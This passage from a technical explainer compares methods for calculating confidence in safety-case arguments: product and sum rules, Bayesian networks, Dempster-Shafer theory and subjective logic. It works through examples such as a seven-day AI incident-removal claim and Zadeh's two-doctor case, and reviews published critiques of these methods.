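In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby offered only the sum of doubts and the product, and expected any reasonable estimate to fall between the two. In this example, the range is 0.55 to 0.612, which excludes all the other results in the table. Their 2025 report describes both rules as highly conservative and largely insensitive to the shape of the argument, and no longer recommends them for general use. It keeps them for steps where they fit and for finding places that need further investigation.

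The higher results come from changing the argument, not from estimating the same argument more optimistically. An assessor who switches from multiplying confidences to multiplying doubts no longer assumes that all three conditions must hold. She assumes that any one of them is enough to establish the claim, and she needs a reason for this in the argument itself.

### How a second line of evidence can lower confidence

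The product of doubts gave 99.5% confidence for testing and static analysis together, but this relies on a side-claim that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that an assessor is 90% confident in the side-claim, and multiply to get 0.9 × 0.995 ≈ 0.895. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. Here the developer would have done better with testing alone, which gave 95%.

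To see where the loss comes from, we can write out the full calculation for a claim C and a side-claim W:

P(C) = P(W) × P(C | W) + P(not W) × P(C | not W).

Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim keeps only the first half. It sets P(C | not W) to zero, as though the tests became worthless once the assessor learned that static analysis had the same blind spots. If the 95% from testing would still stand, the result is

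0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905.

The second line then raises confidence from 95% to 99.05%. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, it raises confidence only if the assessor is more than about 95.5% sure of the side-claim.

Whether the tests keep their value depends on why the side-claim fails. If the two methods are less independent than the developer thought, the tests are as good as before. If the methods are inadequate because neither examines an important part of the program, the 95% was too high, and giving the tests no credit is the cautious choice.

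The developer can avoid the problem by separating the two conditions. For example, an assessor might be 98% confident that the methods cover the whole program, and 92% confident that they are independent if they do. Giving no credit when coverage fails, but keeping the 95% when only independence fails, she gets

0.98 × (0.92 × 0.995 + 0.08 × 0.95) ≈ 0.972.

Multiplying by both side-claims would have given about 0.897.

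### Confidence in the seven-day claim

Barrett and colleagues assign illustrative probabilities to all seven components of the seven-day argument and multiply the probability for each subclaim's evidence by the probability for its side-claim.

| Subclaim | Probability given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
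| Removal within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component, the side-claim on sequence, gets 0.8.

The doubts about the three subclaims are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44. They add up to 1.15, which is more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives the parent claim a confidence of 0. This means that the rule cannot guarantee any confidence in the claim, not that the claim is false.

Multiplying the three results gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.218, or 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby stop there because they leave out the side-claim on sequence in this example. Barrett and colleagues include it, which reduces confidence to about 17%.

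Bloomfield and Rushby regard the 21.8% as exact because they read the three figures as a conditional chain. The revision deadline runs from detection, and removal follows from the revised safety case, so they think the later figures already assume that the earlier steps succeeded. This is a plausible reading of the subclaims, but their wording doesn't show how the assessor's beliefs are connected. If she learned that the monitoring catches every novel attack within a day, she would probably think better of the company and become more confident in the other two subclaims. Barrett and colleagues mention shared budgets, staff and research as reasons for such a connection. The 0.81 and 0.56 belong in the chain only if she estimated them on the assumption that detection works.

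Better conditional estimates could raise the result, but not by much. With invented figures of 0.9 for revision and 0.75 for removal, the chain gives 0.48 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.324 before including the side-claim on sequence. The result cannot exceed 0.48, the figure for detection, however the subclaims are related.

An assessor can also use the calculation to compare improvements. Barrett and colleagues suppose that the developer refutes the objection that past attacks stayed hidden for weeks. This would raise the probability for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and confidence in the parent claim from 17% to 25%. Refuting the objection that executives would resist a shutdown would raise the probability for removal from 0.8 to 0.9, but confidence in the parent claim would rise only to 20%. On these figures, the objection about detection deserves attention first, unless it is much harder to resolve.

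Different rules can apply at different steps of the same argument. Suppose criminal chat forums and shared threat reports are independent and would each give 0.6 for detection. The product of doubts combines them into 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which the assessor multiplies by the other six components to get about 24% for the parent claim. Even perfect detection and a perfect side-claim would raise this only to 36%, because doubts about the other components remain.

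The 17% also differs from confidence in the parent claim, because it is the probability that every component of the argument holds. Barrett and colleagues treat the components as both sufficient and necessary for the parent claim, but quick revision could make up for slow detection, so the claim could be true even if a component fails. If an assessor saw a 30% chance of meeting the limit when some component fails, her confidence in the parent claim would be 0.174 + 0.826 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42. A low result is therefore better evidence that the argument is weak than that the company will miss the limit. It is still a reason not to rely on this argument, because the additional 25 percentage points come from a guess that nothing in the argument supports.

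### The effect of length

Barrett and colleagues then work backwards. They ask how confident an assessor would need to be in each of the seven components to reach 95% for the parent claim, if all seven had the same confidence p. For the product rule,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

For the sum of doubts,

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929.

Both rules require about 99.3% confidence in each component. The highest figure in the paper's example is 90%, so doubt about even the best-supported components would have to fall from 10% to 0.7%. The paper expects this to be extremely difficult where the figures depend on judgements about future events, such as whether executives will shut down a profitable system.

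The two rules give similar results because the doubts are small and rarely coincide. Each component's doubt can be roughly 5% divided by the number of components, so with 50 components, each needs about 99.9% confidence.

Real safety cases can be longer still. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports the sizes of six published arguments, which average 110 pieces of evidence. The table treats each piece as one necessary component and leaves out all the side-claims.

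| Components | Confidence each needs for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each has 99% (product) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 110 | 99.95% | 33% |

These results apply only where the argument needs every component. Adding a necessary claim always lowers the total confidence unless the claim is certain, which creates an incentive to leave necessary claims out. Barrett and colleagues point out that a thorough safety case, which writes down more of its conditions, will therefore tend to score lower than a careless one.

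Multiplying the confidence in each step can give a more detailed argument a lower score, partly because assessors score careless arguments too highly. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. For more critical software, it requires detailed low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the program. For less critical software, developers can argue directly from the high-level requirements to the program. Intuitively, two small steps deserve more confidence than one large one, but two steps at 0.95 each give 0.90, which is lower than 0.95 for a single large step. However, the large step has to cover everything that could go wrong in both small ones, so an assessor who gives it 0.95 has probably overlooked something. If she gives it 0.85, the longer argument scores higher.

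Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors adjust the result of any step by a factor that has no fixed value, for example to give more credit to an argument with small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments make assessments harder to reproduce and compare, and suggest that assessors at least give their reasons. Without stated reasons, an assessor could change a result of 17% just because they dislike it.

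### Bayesian networks

When several subclaims depend on the same thing, assessors can represent the dependence in a Bayesian network. In this diagram, each node stands for something uncertain, and arrows run to it from the nodes it depends on. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those nodes' values. Software combines the tables and, when an assessor fixes the value of one node, recalculates the probabilities of the others.

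A small invented network for the seven-day argument might have a node for whether the company's safety team is well staffed, with arrows to detection, revision and removal. Suppose this has a 50% chance, and each subclaim has a probability of 0.9 if the team is well staffed and 0.5 if it is not. Each subclaim taken alone then has a probability of 0.7, and multiplying the three gives 0.343. The network treats the two situations separately:

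0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.427.

A conditional chain would give the same answer, but the assessor would have to know that confidence in revision rises to 0.757 if detection works, and that confidence in removal rises to 0.806 if detection and revision both work. Most people would find it easier to estimate the effect of staffing.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a more complicated example, about using tests to show that software is correct. A test oracle, which may be a person or another program, decides whether the software's output in each test is right. Developers derive the software and the oracle from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can therefore produce both faulty software and an oracle that fails to detect the fault.

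The example uses these assumptions:

- The specification has a 99% chance of being correct.
- The software has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is not.
- Correct software always passes if the oracle is correct, and passes half the time if the oracle is bad.
- Incorrect software has a 5% chance of passing if the oracle is correct, and 30% if it is bad.

The oracle is hard to check directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a node for the testability of the specification, meaning how likely tests derived from it are to reveal whether it is correct. They suppose that testability is high for 95% of correct specifications and 20% of incorrect ones. If the specification is correct, the oracle has a 99% chance of being correct when testability is high and a 70% chance when it is low. If the specification is incorrect, the oracle is almost always incorrect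 too.

They then compare the results before and after requiring high testability.

| Probability | Without the requirement | With high testability |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect software passes the tests | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct software passes the tests | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Software that passes is correct | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Software that fails is correct | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Most of the 99.49% confidence after the original tests comes from the assumptions, which imply a 98.5% chance that the software is correct before anyone tests it. Passing the original tests multiplies the odds of correctness by only about 3 (98.53 divided by 33.07), compared with about 7.5 when testability is high.

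The bottom row also shows that, without the requirement, software that fails the tests is more likely to be correct than incorrect, because most of the software is correct and a bad oracle rejects half of it. Engineers who investigated a failure would often find nothing wrong with the software and might begin to ignore failures.

The published figures of 33.07% and 13.33% don't follow from the stated assumptions, which give incorrect software a 13.7% chance of passing without the high-testability requirement and 7.6% with it. The published figures would require incorrect software to have about an 86% chance of passing under a bad oracle, instead of the stated 30%. The requirement lowers the chance that incorrect software passes in either case. Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the probabilities and care more about the relationships, but a reader checking a real safety case would need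 the tables and the results to agree.

They also assess the same argument without a network, by averaging their confidence in the specification (99%), the tests (97%) and the oracle (92%). The average is 96%, and it rises to 98% after they add support for the oracle. Averaging is doubtful here because the three subclaims do not cover separate circumstances. Passing a test means little if the oracle is bad, however good the specification is. If the claim needs all three subclaims and they are independent, multiplying the original confidences gives 88% rather than 96%.

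Bloomfield and Rushby recommend ordinary propagation by default, and networks for steps where the subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. The argument does not record these dependencies, so an assessor cannot derive a network from it automatically. Somebody who knows the system has to notice, for example, that the oracle and the software share a specification, or that the monitoring and shutdown teams share a budget.

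Simpler networks follow the structure of the argument. Diemert and Weber analyse a method by Hobbs and Lloyd in which the assessor states whether a parent claim needs all its subclaims or only some. The assessor also weights each subclaim by its influence on the parent and sets a "leakage" figure for uncertainty that the subclaims do not explain. The weights can account for the possibility that quick revision makes up for slow detection. For example, if each false subclaim reduces belief in the seven-day claim by 70% instead of reducing it to zero, and leakage of 0.2 replaces the side-claim on sequence, confidence is about 31% instead of 17%.

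This method requires n + 2 decisions for each step with n subclaims. Diemert and Weber estimate that an assessor would have to make 971 decisions for an argument with about 350 nodes, or 480 decisions, taking about 14 hours, if software supplied sensible defaults for four steps in five.

These hours come from assumed times of five minutes per piece of evidence and 30 seconds per decision about a step. With 132 pieces of evidence, about 11 of the 14 hours go into judging the evidence. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that somebody approved a document, but not to decide whether a set of drills represents real attacks. If each piece of evidence took an hour, the total would be about 135 hours. The estimate also leaves out the time to look for shared causes, since these networks contain only the links already in the argument.

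## Separating ignorance from disbelief

The calculations so far don't distinguish between a probability based on a lot of evidence and one based on very little. An assessor who puts the detection subclaim at 0.6 may have weighed a lot of evidence that points both ways, or she may have seen almost none. In the first case, a few more drills will hardly change her estimate, and the company has to improve the monitoring to raise it. In the second, a few drills could move her estimate a long way in either direction.

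Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, compares two probability estimates of 0.5, one for a fair coin landing heads and one for life on a planet in a particular solar system. The first is informative because we know how coins behave, but the second may only mean "I don't know".

Ordinary probability can also force an expert to claim knowledge she lacks. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes a system failure that any of three components could have caused. The expert gives component A a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about B and C. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a common practice is to split the rest equally, which gives B and C a precise 0.35 each despite her ignorance.

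Hafver and colleagues avoid this by rating such claims "uncertain". Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic keep the numbers but record ignorance separately.

### Belief and plausibility

In Dempster-Shafer theory, the assessor distributes a total belief mass of 1, and she can give it to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of noisy sensors that have to tell whether a signal light is red, yellow or green. Suppose the readings justify a mass of 0.4 for red, 0.1 for yellow, 0.3 for "red or yellow" and 0.2 for "any of the three" (invented figures). Two quantities follow from the masses:

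- Belief in a statement is the sum of the masses of all sets that guarantee it.
- Plausibility of a statement is 1 minus belief in its negation.

Belief in red is 0.4 and belief in "yellow or green" is 0.1, so the plausibility of red is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The gap of 0.5 between the belief in red and its plausibility is ignorance. Likewise, the expert on the failed component can put 0.3 on A and 0.7 on "B or C" without dividing the 0.7 between B and C.

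Dempster's rule combines evidence from two independent sources. The assessor multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second, and assigns the product to the possibilities shared by the sets those two masses were assigned to. If the sets share none, the sources conflict there and she discards the product. She then divides the remaining products by 1 − K, where K is the sum of the discarded products.

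The rule gives sensible results when the sources agree. If the mass on the detection subclaim being true is 0.6 from drills and 0.5 from incident records, with the rest uncommitted in each case, the combined mass for "true" is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as the product of doubts gives.

### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh constructed a case in which the rule gives a startling result. In the usual telling, two doctors examine the same patient. The first puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on a tumour, and the second puts 0.9 on concussion and 0.1 on a tumour. The only diagnosis they share is the tumour, with a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The other 0.99 is conflict, so the rule gives the tumour

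0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.

Both doctors thought a tumour unlikely, but combining their judgements makes it certain. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, shows that the combined belief in a tumour is 1 whenever both doctors assign it a positive mass, however small.

The tumour gets all the combined mass because the first doctor gives concussion no mass and the second gives meningitis none. If both doctors are completely reliable, they have ruled out everything except the tumour, and the answer is correct. A doctor who might be mistaken should keep some mass for "any of the three". If each doctor moves 0.01 there from their favoured diagnosis, the combined mass on the tumour falls from 1 to 0.40. If each moves 0.05, it falls to 0.19, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.40 each.

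Rolf Haenni defended the rule by arguing that the example is misleading. *DSmT* objects that he solved a modified version of the problem. The calculation with the reserved mass also modifies the problem, but the change is sensible for a safety assessment because no reviewer should claim to be infallible.

Other researchers changed the rule instead. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of their proposed rules on the original example. The table also includes plain averaging, one of the methods in Sentz and Ferson's survey.

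| Rule | Treatment of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and rescales the rest | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | Leaves it on "none of these", since the list may be incomplete | Tumour 0.01, none of these 0.99 |
| Yager | Moves it to "any of the three" | Tumour 0.01, any of the three 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moves each conflicting product to "one or the other" | Tumour 0.01, meningitis or concussion 0.81, tumour or meningitis 0.09, tumour or concussion 0.09 |
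| Averaging | Does not multiply the masses | Meningitis 0.45, concussion 0.45, tumour 0.10 |

Yager's result is the easiest to defend in a safety review, because two reviewers who contradict each other have mostly shown that nobody knows yet. But an assessor who can choose among these rules after seeing the evidence can get almost any answer. She might use Dempster's rule only when conflict is below a limit, such as 0.70, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* questions why anyone should then accept a result at a conflict of 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001.

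*A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) proposes another rule and tests it on Zadeh's example. Bloomfield and Rushby take the large number of alternative rules as a sign that nobody has settled the matter satisfactorily.

In a safety case, the assessor can also prevent conflict from arising. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, set disbelief in every leaf claim to zero, so that whatever is not confidence is uncertainty. They can then use ordinary software for Bayesian networks. For example, with confidence of 0.8 in test results and 0.7 in a formal verification, and links of strength 0.9 and 0.7 to the parent claim, confidence in the parent is

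0.72 + 0.49 − 0.72 × 0.49 ≈ 0.857.

A 65-node network for a rehabilitation robot could be computed within minutes. The drawback is that a refuted claim looks the same as an untested one. In the seven-day argument, the drill in which detection took three days could only reduce confidence in the detection subclaim, and could not count as evidence that the subclaim is false.

### Opinions in subjective logic

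Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, adds a starting point for cases with little evidence. An opinion about a claim has four parts:

- belief b, the mass in support of the claim being true
- disbelief d, the mass in support of it being false
- uncertainty u, the uncommitted mass
- base rate a, the probability the assessor would use with no evidence at all.

Belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) add up to 1. The expected probability of the claim is b + a × u, where the base rate a sets how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8), given in the order (b, d, u), both have an expected probability of 0.6. An assessor who has weighed a lot of mixed evidence would hold the first opinion, while one who has seen almost no evidence would hold the second.

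An assessor can calculate an opinion from test counts. For r passes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W is usually 2 and determines how quickly evidence replaces uncertainty.

| Test record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 passes in 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
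| 19 passes in 20 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 190 passes in 200 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The last two records have the same pass rate, but the longer one leaves about a ninth as much uncertainty. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that describes how plausible each pass rate is. The central 95% of the curve runs from about 76% to 99% after 19 passes in 20, and from about 91% to 97% after 190 in 200.

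The first two rows both have an expected probability of 0.5, but new evidence changes it by different amounts. Five new passes raise it to 0.86 if there were no earlier tests, but only to 0.59 if there were 10 passes in 20 earlier tests.

A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior gets the same expected probabilities, so subjective logic adds no information at this stage. Its practical advantage is that it records the uncertainty of every claim in an argument. The base rate still has to be justified, because a base rate of 0.5 gives an unexamined claim an expected probability of 0.5, which is high for a claim such as "monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day".

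### Combining opinions

When a parent claim needs two independent subclaims, the assessor uses conjunction. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) sets out the general formulas. If both base rates are 0.5, they become

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

u = u₁u₂ + 2(b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3,

with a new base rate of 0.25.

These formulas can turn ignorance into belief. Suppose the first subclaim is certainly true and nobody knows anything about the second. The formula gives the pair a belief of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.67, where we might expect a belief of zero. The expected probability is still 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.5, as it should be, because the formula moves some of the uncertainty into belief to make up for the pair's lower base rate. A reader who looks only at the belief would think somebody had found evidence for the pair. The operators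 also only approximate the exact combination of the underlying distributions, so *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) checks them against simulations.

Deduction derives an opinion about a conclusion from an opinion about a premise. It works like the full calculation for testing and static analysis, which also allowed for a false side-claim, but it uses opinions instead of probabilities. The assessor therefore has to judge the conclusion twice, once assuming the premise is true and once assuming it is false.

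Fusion combines several opinions about the same claim. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) explains that cumulative fusion suits observers who have seen separate evidence, and averaging fusion suits observers who have interpreted the same evidence. Suppose two assessors each report 19 passes in 20 tests. If they watched different tests, cumulative fusion adds the counts to get 38 passes in 40, and uncertainty falls from 0.09 to 0.05. If they watched the same 20 tests, averaging fusion leaves uncertainty at 0.09, whereas cumulative fusion would mistakenly count each test twice and nearly halve it.

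Cumulative fusion also treats conflicting evidence less drastically than Dempster's rule does. If one set of tests gives 19 passes in 20 and another gives one in 20, the result is belief of 0.48, disbelief of 0.48 and uncertainty of 0.05. The assessor can see from these values that there is plenty of evidence and that it conflicts. However, subjective logic's fusion operators include an extension of Dempster's rule, as *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) notes, so the assessor still has to choose the operator with care.

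### Updating confidence during operation

In 2024, Benjamin Herd and Simon Burton proposed using subjective logic to work out how much machine-learning metrics contribute to safety. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues extend this work from fixed arguments to arguments that change while the system operates. Their example is a driving function that has to recognise construction zones on highways, with a machine-learning component that detects traffic cones.

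In tests at design time, the component detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The formulas turn these counts into belief of 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.0008. This uncertainty reflects only the number of cones, not, for instance, the quality of the test images, so the team added more uncertainty by hand.

The opinion applies to a claim about the component's performance, but 95.66% is a detection rate, not the probability that the rate is high enough. If the safety requirement were 99%, the same 2,440 cones would be overwhelming evidence that the component fails it, but the formula would still give a belief of 0.956. An assessor should therefore state the required rate in the claim and use the Beta distribution to calculate how likely the component is to meet it.

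During operation, a monitor checks each video frame. A frame counts as a violation if the component misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor converts the counts into an opinion. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If two of the ten are violations, belief falls to 0.67 and disbelief rises to 0.17, while uncertainty stays at 0.17.

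The update first uses cumulative fusion to add the new evidence to the opinion about the claim. A second operator, the "refuting challenger", then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the monitor's opinion, without changing the uncertainty.

This is harsh on the cone opinion without the uncertainty added by hand. After a window with two violations, fusion alone lowers belief from 0.956 to 0.955. If the challenger then moves a sixth of the belief, matching the disbelief of 0.17, belief drops to 0.80. It would take about 7,550 clean frames to return to 0.95. A less certain starting opinion, like the team's, recovers faster.

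Herd and colleagues intended this departure from Bayesian updating because they want violations to trigger prompt action and a lack of violations to raise confidence only gradually. The drawback is that, after a penalty, belief no longer estimates how often the component works and is better understood as an alarm level.

The team ran the component in a driving simulator. In one scene it missed several cones, probably because objects hid them from view. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. The final opinion was more certain than the original but less favorable to the claim. In a segment without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A night-time segment left some uncertainty because it was too short to provide enough evidence.

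These runs show that the calculation behaves as designed, but not that the resulting confidence is accurate. The published procedure counts a frame with no cones in it as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would raise confidence in cone detection. The method also assumes that the ten-frame windows are independent, although successive frames look much alike. The team plans to relax this assumption, and acknowledges that the thresholds may need extensive tuning and that the results depend on accurate data. In the simulator, the monitor is given the position of every cone, but on a real road it would need some other way to detect a missed cone. The company has the same difficulty with undetected cyberattacks.

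### Confidence across a whole argument

Herd worked with Kelly, Sabsch and Gauerhof on the wider problem of calculating confidence in a complete argument. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, they assign an opinion to every claim, piece of evidence and assumption, and an operator to every relation between them. They use conjunction where the parent claim needs all its subclaims, a corresponding "or" operator where any one is enough, and fusion where several lines of support concern the same claim.

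Every link also has two opinions for deduction, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. Together they form the link's warrant, the stated reason for accepting the inference. The assessor can derive them from data, expert judgement or a separate confidence argument. She can leave a claim conditional on an assumption, or include the assumption in the calculation and mark it as used so that nobody counts it again higher in the argument.

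Their example has a top claim that needs two subclaims. Two lines of support back the first subclaim, but one of them is undeveloped and has full uncertainty. Either of two mitigation measures would be enough to support the second subclaim. For every link, they assume belief of 0.95 and uncertainty of 0.05 if the premise is true, and full disbelief if it is false. The table shows belief, disbelief and uncertainty for three sets of evidence.

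| Evidence | First subclaim | Second subclaim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full uncertainty | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Full belief | 0.91, 0, 0.09 | 0.95, 0, 0.05 | 0.86, 0, 0.14 |
| Mixed | 0.82, 0, 0.18 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.05, 0.21 |

In the mixed case, the three pieces of evidence have belief of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The third also has disbelief of 0.3, but this hardly affects the top claim because the other mitigation measure would be enough. Even with perfect evidence, the top claim would have uncertainty of 0.14, all of it from the links.

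Multiplying the beliefs in the two subclaims and the last link gives 0.82 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66. The other 0.08 of the 0.74 is uncertainty that the conjunction formula turned into belief. A company that required belief of 0.7 before deployment would approve this system because of that conversion, so it should set its threshold on the expected probability or check the uncertainty as well.

The team also varied its opinion about an assumption behind the top claim and found that less confidence in the assumption made the result lower and less precise. However, the case it labels "full uncertainty" has disbelief of 1 and uncertainty of 0, which means total disbelief. Not knowing whether the assumption is true leaves the top claim uncertain, but if the assumption is necessary, knowing that it is false should lead to confident rejection of the claim.

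Herd and colleagues chose these opinions for illustration and did not test the method on a real safety case. They acknowledge that several metrics often depend on the same dataset or AI model, which violates the independence that conjunction and cumulative fusion require. Larger arguments also require eliciting more opinions, and practitioners need a way to translate between opinions and words. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an earlier method by Cyra and Górski that used a 24-point scale combining a decision about a claim with a level of confidence in it.

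### Three assessments in one calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby reject both formalisms for Assurance 2.0. They consider the formalisms plausible for judging evidence but poor at representing the logical reasoning based on that evidence. In their view, such methods are meant to assess three things at once: whether the argument is sound, whether it withstands objections, and how strong it is. Assurance 2.0 assesses these separately, and reviewers deal with the counterevidence before strength is calculated.

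The executives' two-day delay in the seven-day argument shows this danger. A reviewer checking soundness would reject the step, but an assessor using subjective logic could assign the link a belief of 0.7 and continue. The top claim would then get a somewhat lower belief value, even though the argument for it does not work.

The explicit warrants in the compositional method partly address this. They attach doubt about an inference to the link itself, where a reviewer can question the inference and ask for a supporting argument. Assessors can also check soundness and resolve objections first, and use subjective logic only afterwards. That would remove most of the disbelief, and the calculation would still distinguish a claim backed by 200 tests from one backed by 20. However, the method does not require this order, and an assessor in a hurry could skip the first two steps.

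There is more reason to record disbelief once the system is in use, because counterevidence then arrives after reviewers have approved the argument. They cannot reopen it for every bad video frame. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations. If such a drop also sent the argument back to its reviewers, they could decide whether the claim is false, the test evidence was unrepresentative, or the monitor's threshold is wrong. They would need more than the opinion itself to decide between these explanations.

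## How well the methods have stood up to testing

Researchers who propose a way of calculating confidence usually demonstrate it on one small argument and get a believable figure, but the same calculation might give an absurd result for another argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, looked for such results in twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one uses weighted averages.

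For each method, they noted its proposers' claims and evidence. They then tried to reproduce the published worked example, to check that they had understood the method. Finally, they changed some inputs and looked for an output that no sensible assessor would accept. Where possible, they kept the original weights and combination rules so that nobody could blame a strange result on badly chosen settings.

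They reproduced ten of the twelve examples, but one required the proposers' software as well as the paper, and another required finding missing settings by trial and error. They found counterexamples to nine of the ten methods. They judged the published example for the tenth, by Hobbs and Lloyd, unsuitable for building a counterexample, so that method has not passed the test either.

Graydon and Holloway used their own expertise to judge which results were implausible. Their counterexamples show that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does on typical arguments. They accept that a method with occasional failures might still do better than the alternatives, but they want studies of typical analysts before anyone recommends it for that reason.

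Bloomfield and Rushby replied in their 2025 report that their own method avoids the counterexamples, mainly because assessors calculate confidence only after reviewers have found the argument sound.

### One weak subclaim among many strong ones

In a method by Ayoub and colleagues, the assessor divides a total of 1 among "sufficient", "insufficient" and "uncertain" for each piece of evidence, and averages the results over the hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended the published example from two hazards to 21.

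| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The proof for one hazard is worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating records contradict the claim about one hazard | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

In the second version, somebody entered the wrong premises into the proof software, so the proof does not show that the hazard is gone. In the third, a hazard has occurred far more often than the safety limit allows. The overall result hardly changes because each hazard has only 1/21 of the weight. Ayoub and colleagues rejected one of their own arguments because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. By that standard, all three versions are acceptable.

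A method by Denney, Pai and Habli has a similar problem. Their example concerns an aircraft's airspeed probe. When Graydon and Holloway assumed that the probe was known to fail too often, the most likely rating for the top claim fell only from "high" to "medium", even though the system depends on the probe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would never accept such a weak subclaim as true, so the developer would have to correct the case before anyone calculated confidence. They concede that their own rules are not particularly sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. For example, 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 5% still average 90.5%.

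The reply works for these examples because the assessor already knows about the wrong premises and the bad operating record. It works less well for a subclaim that reviewers accept with little confidence. If one subclaim is at 60% and the other 19 are at 95%, the average is about 93%, about two points lower than if all 20 were at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numerical assessment to expose weakly supported subclaims like this one. It can if someone looks at the individual figures, but a decision-maker who sees only the overall figure will miss the problem.

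### Splitting one claim into ten

Engineers can count two dangerous states as one hazard or as two without changing the system or the evidence. Graydon and Holloway argue that this choice should not substantially affect confidence in safety.

They test this on the version with the worthless proof by merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, which leaves three. They report that sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079 and that the method now rejects the argument. This appears to be an arithmetic mistake. The three remaining hazards have sufficiencies of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which average 0.555. Dividing their sum by 21, the original number of hazards, gives 0.079. With the correct average, uncertainty is only 0.075, so the method would still accept the argument.

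The criticism still holds after the correction, because 0.555 is well below 0.765. Another of their examples does not contain this mistake. It concerns Yamamoto's method, which rates claims from −2 to 2. Merging nine well-supported hazards into one lowers the whole system's rating from 1.85 to 1.25, or from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem with simpler numbers. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the assessor replaces the first with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, the average becomes

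(10 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 11 ≈ 0.909.

They consider the example contrived, since an argument of this kind usually divides naturally into particular subclaims. Where there is some choice, they expect confidence in the subclaims to depend on how the argument is divided. They compare this to splitting a test campaign into ten parts, each of which would deserve less confidence than the whole.

Splitting evidence lowers confidence in each part, because each part contains fewer tests. Splitting a claim has the opposite effect. If hazards 1 to 10 are all under control, then hazard 1 is, so confidence in the claim about hazard 1 must be at least as high as confidence in the claim about all ten. Even for the test campaign, the average would stay at 72.5% only if confidence in each part fell to about 75%, and nothing guarantees that it would.

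A better answer is to split the weight along with the claim. If the original subclaim had half the weight, each of its ten parts should have 5%:

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725.

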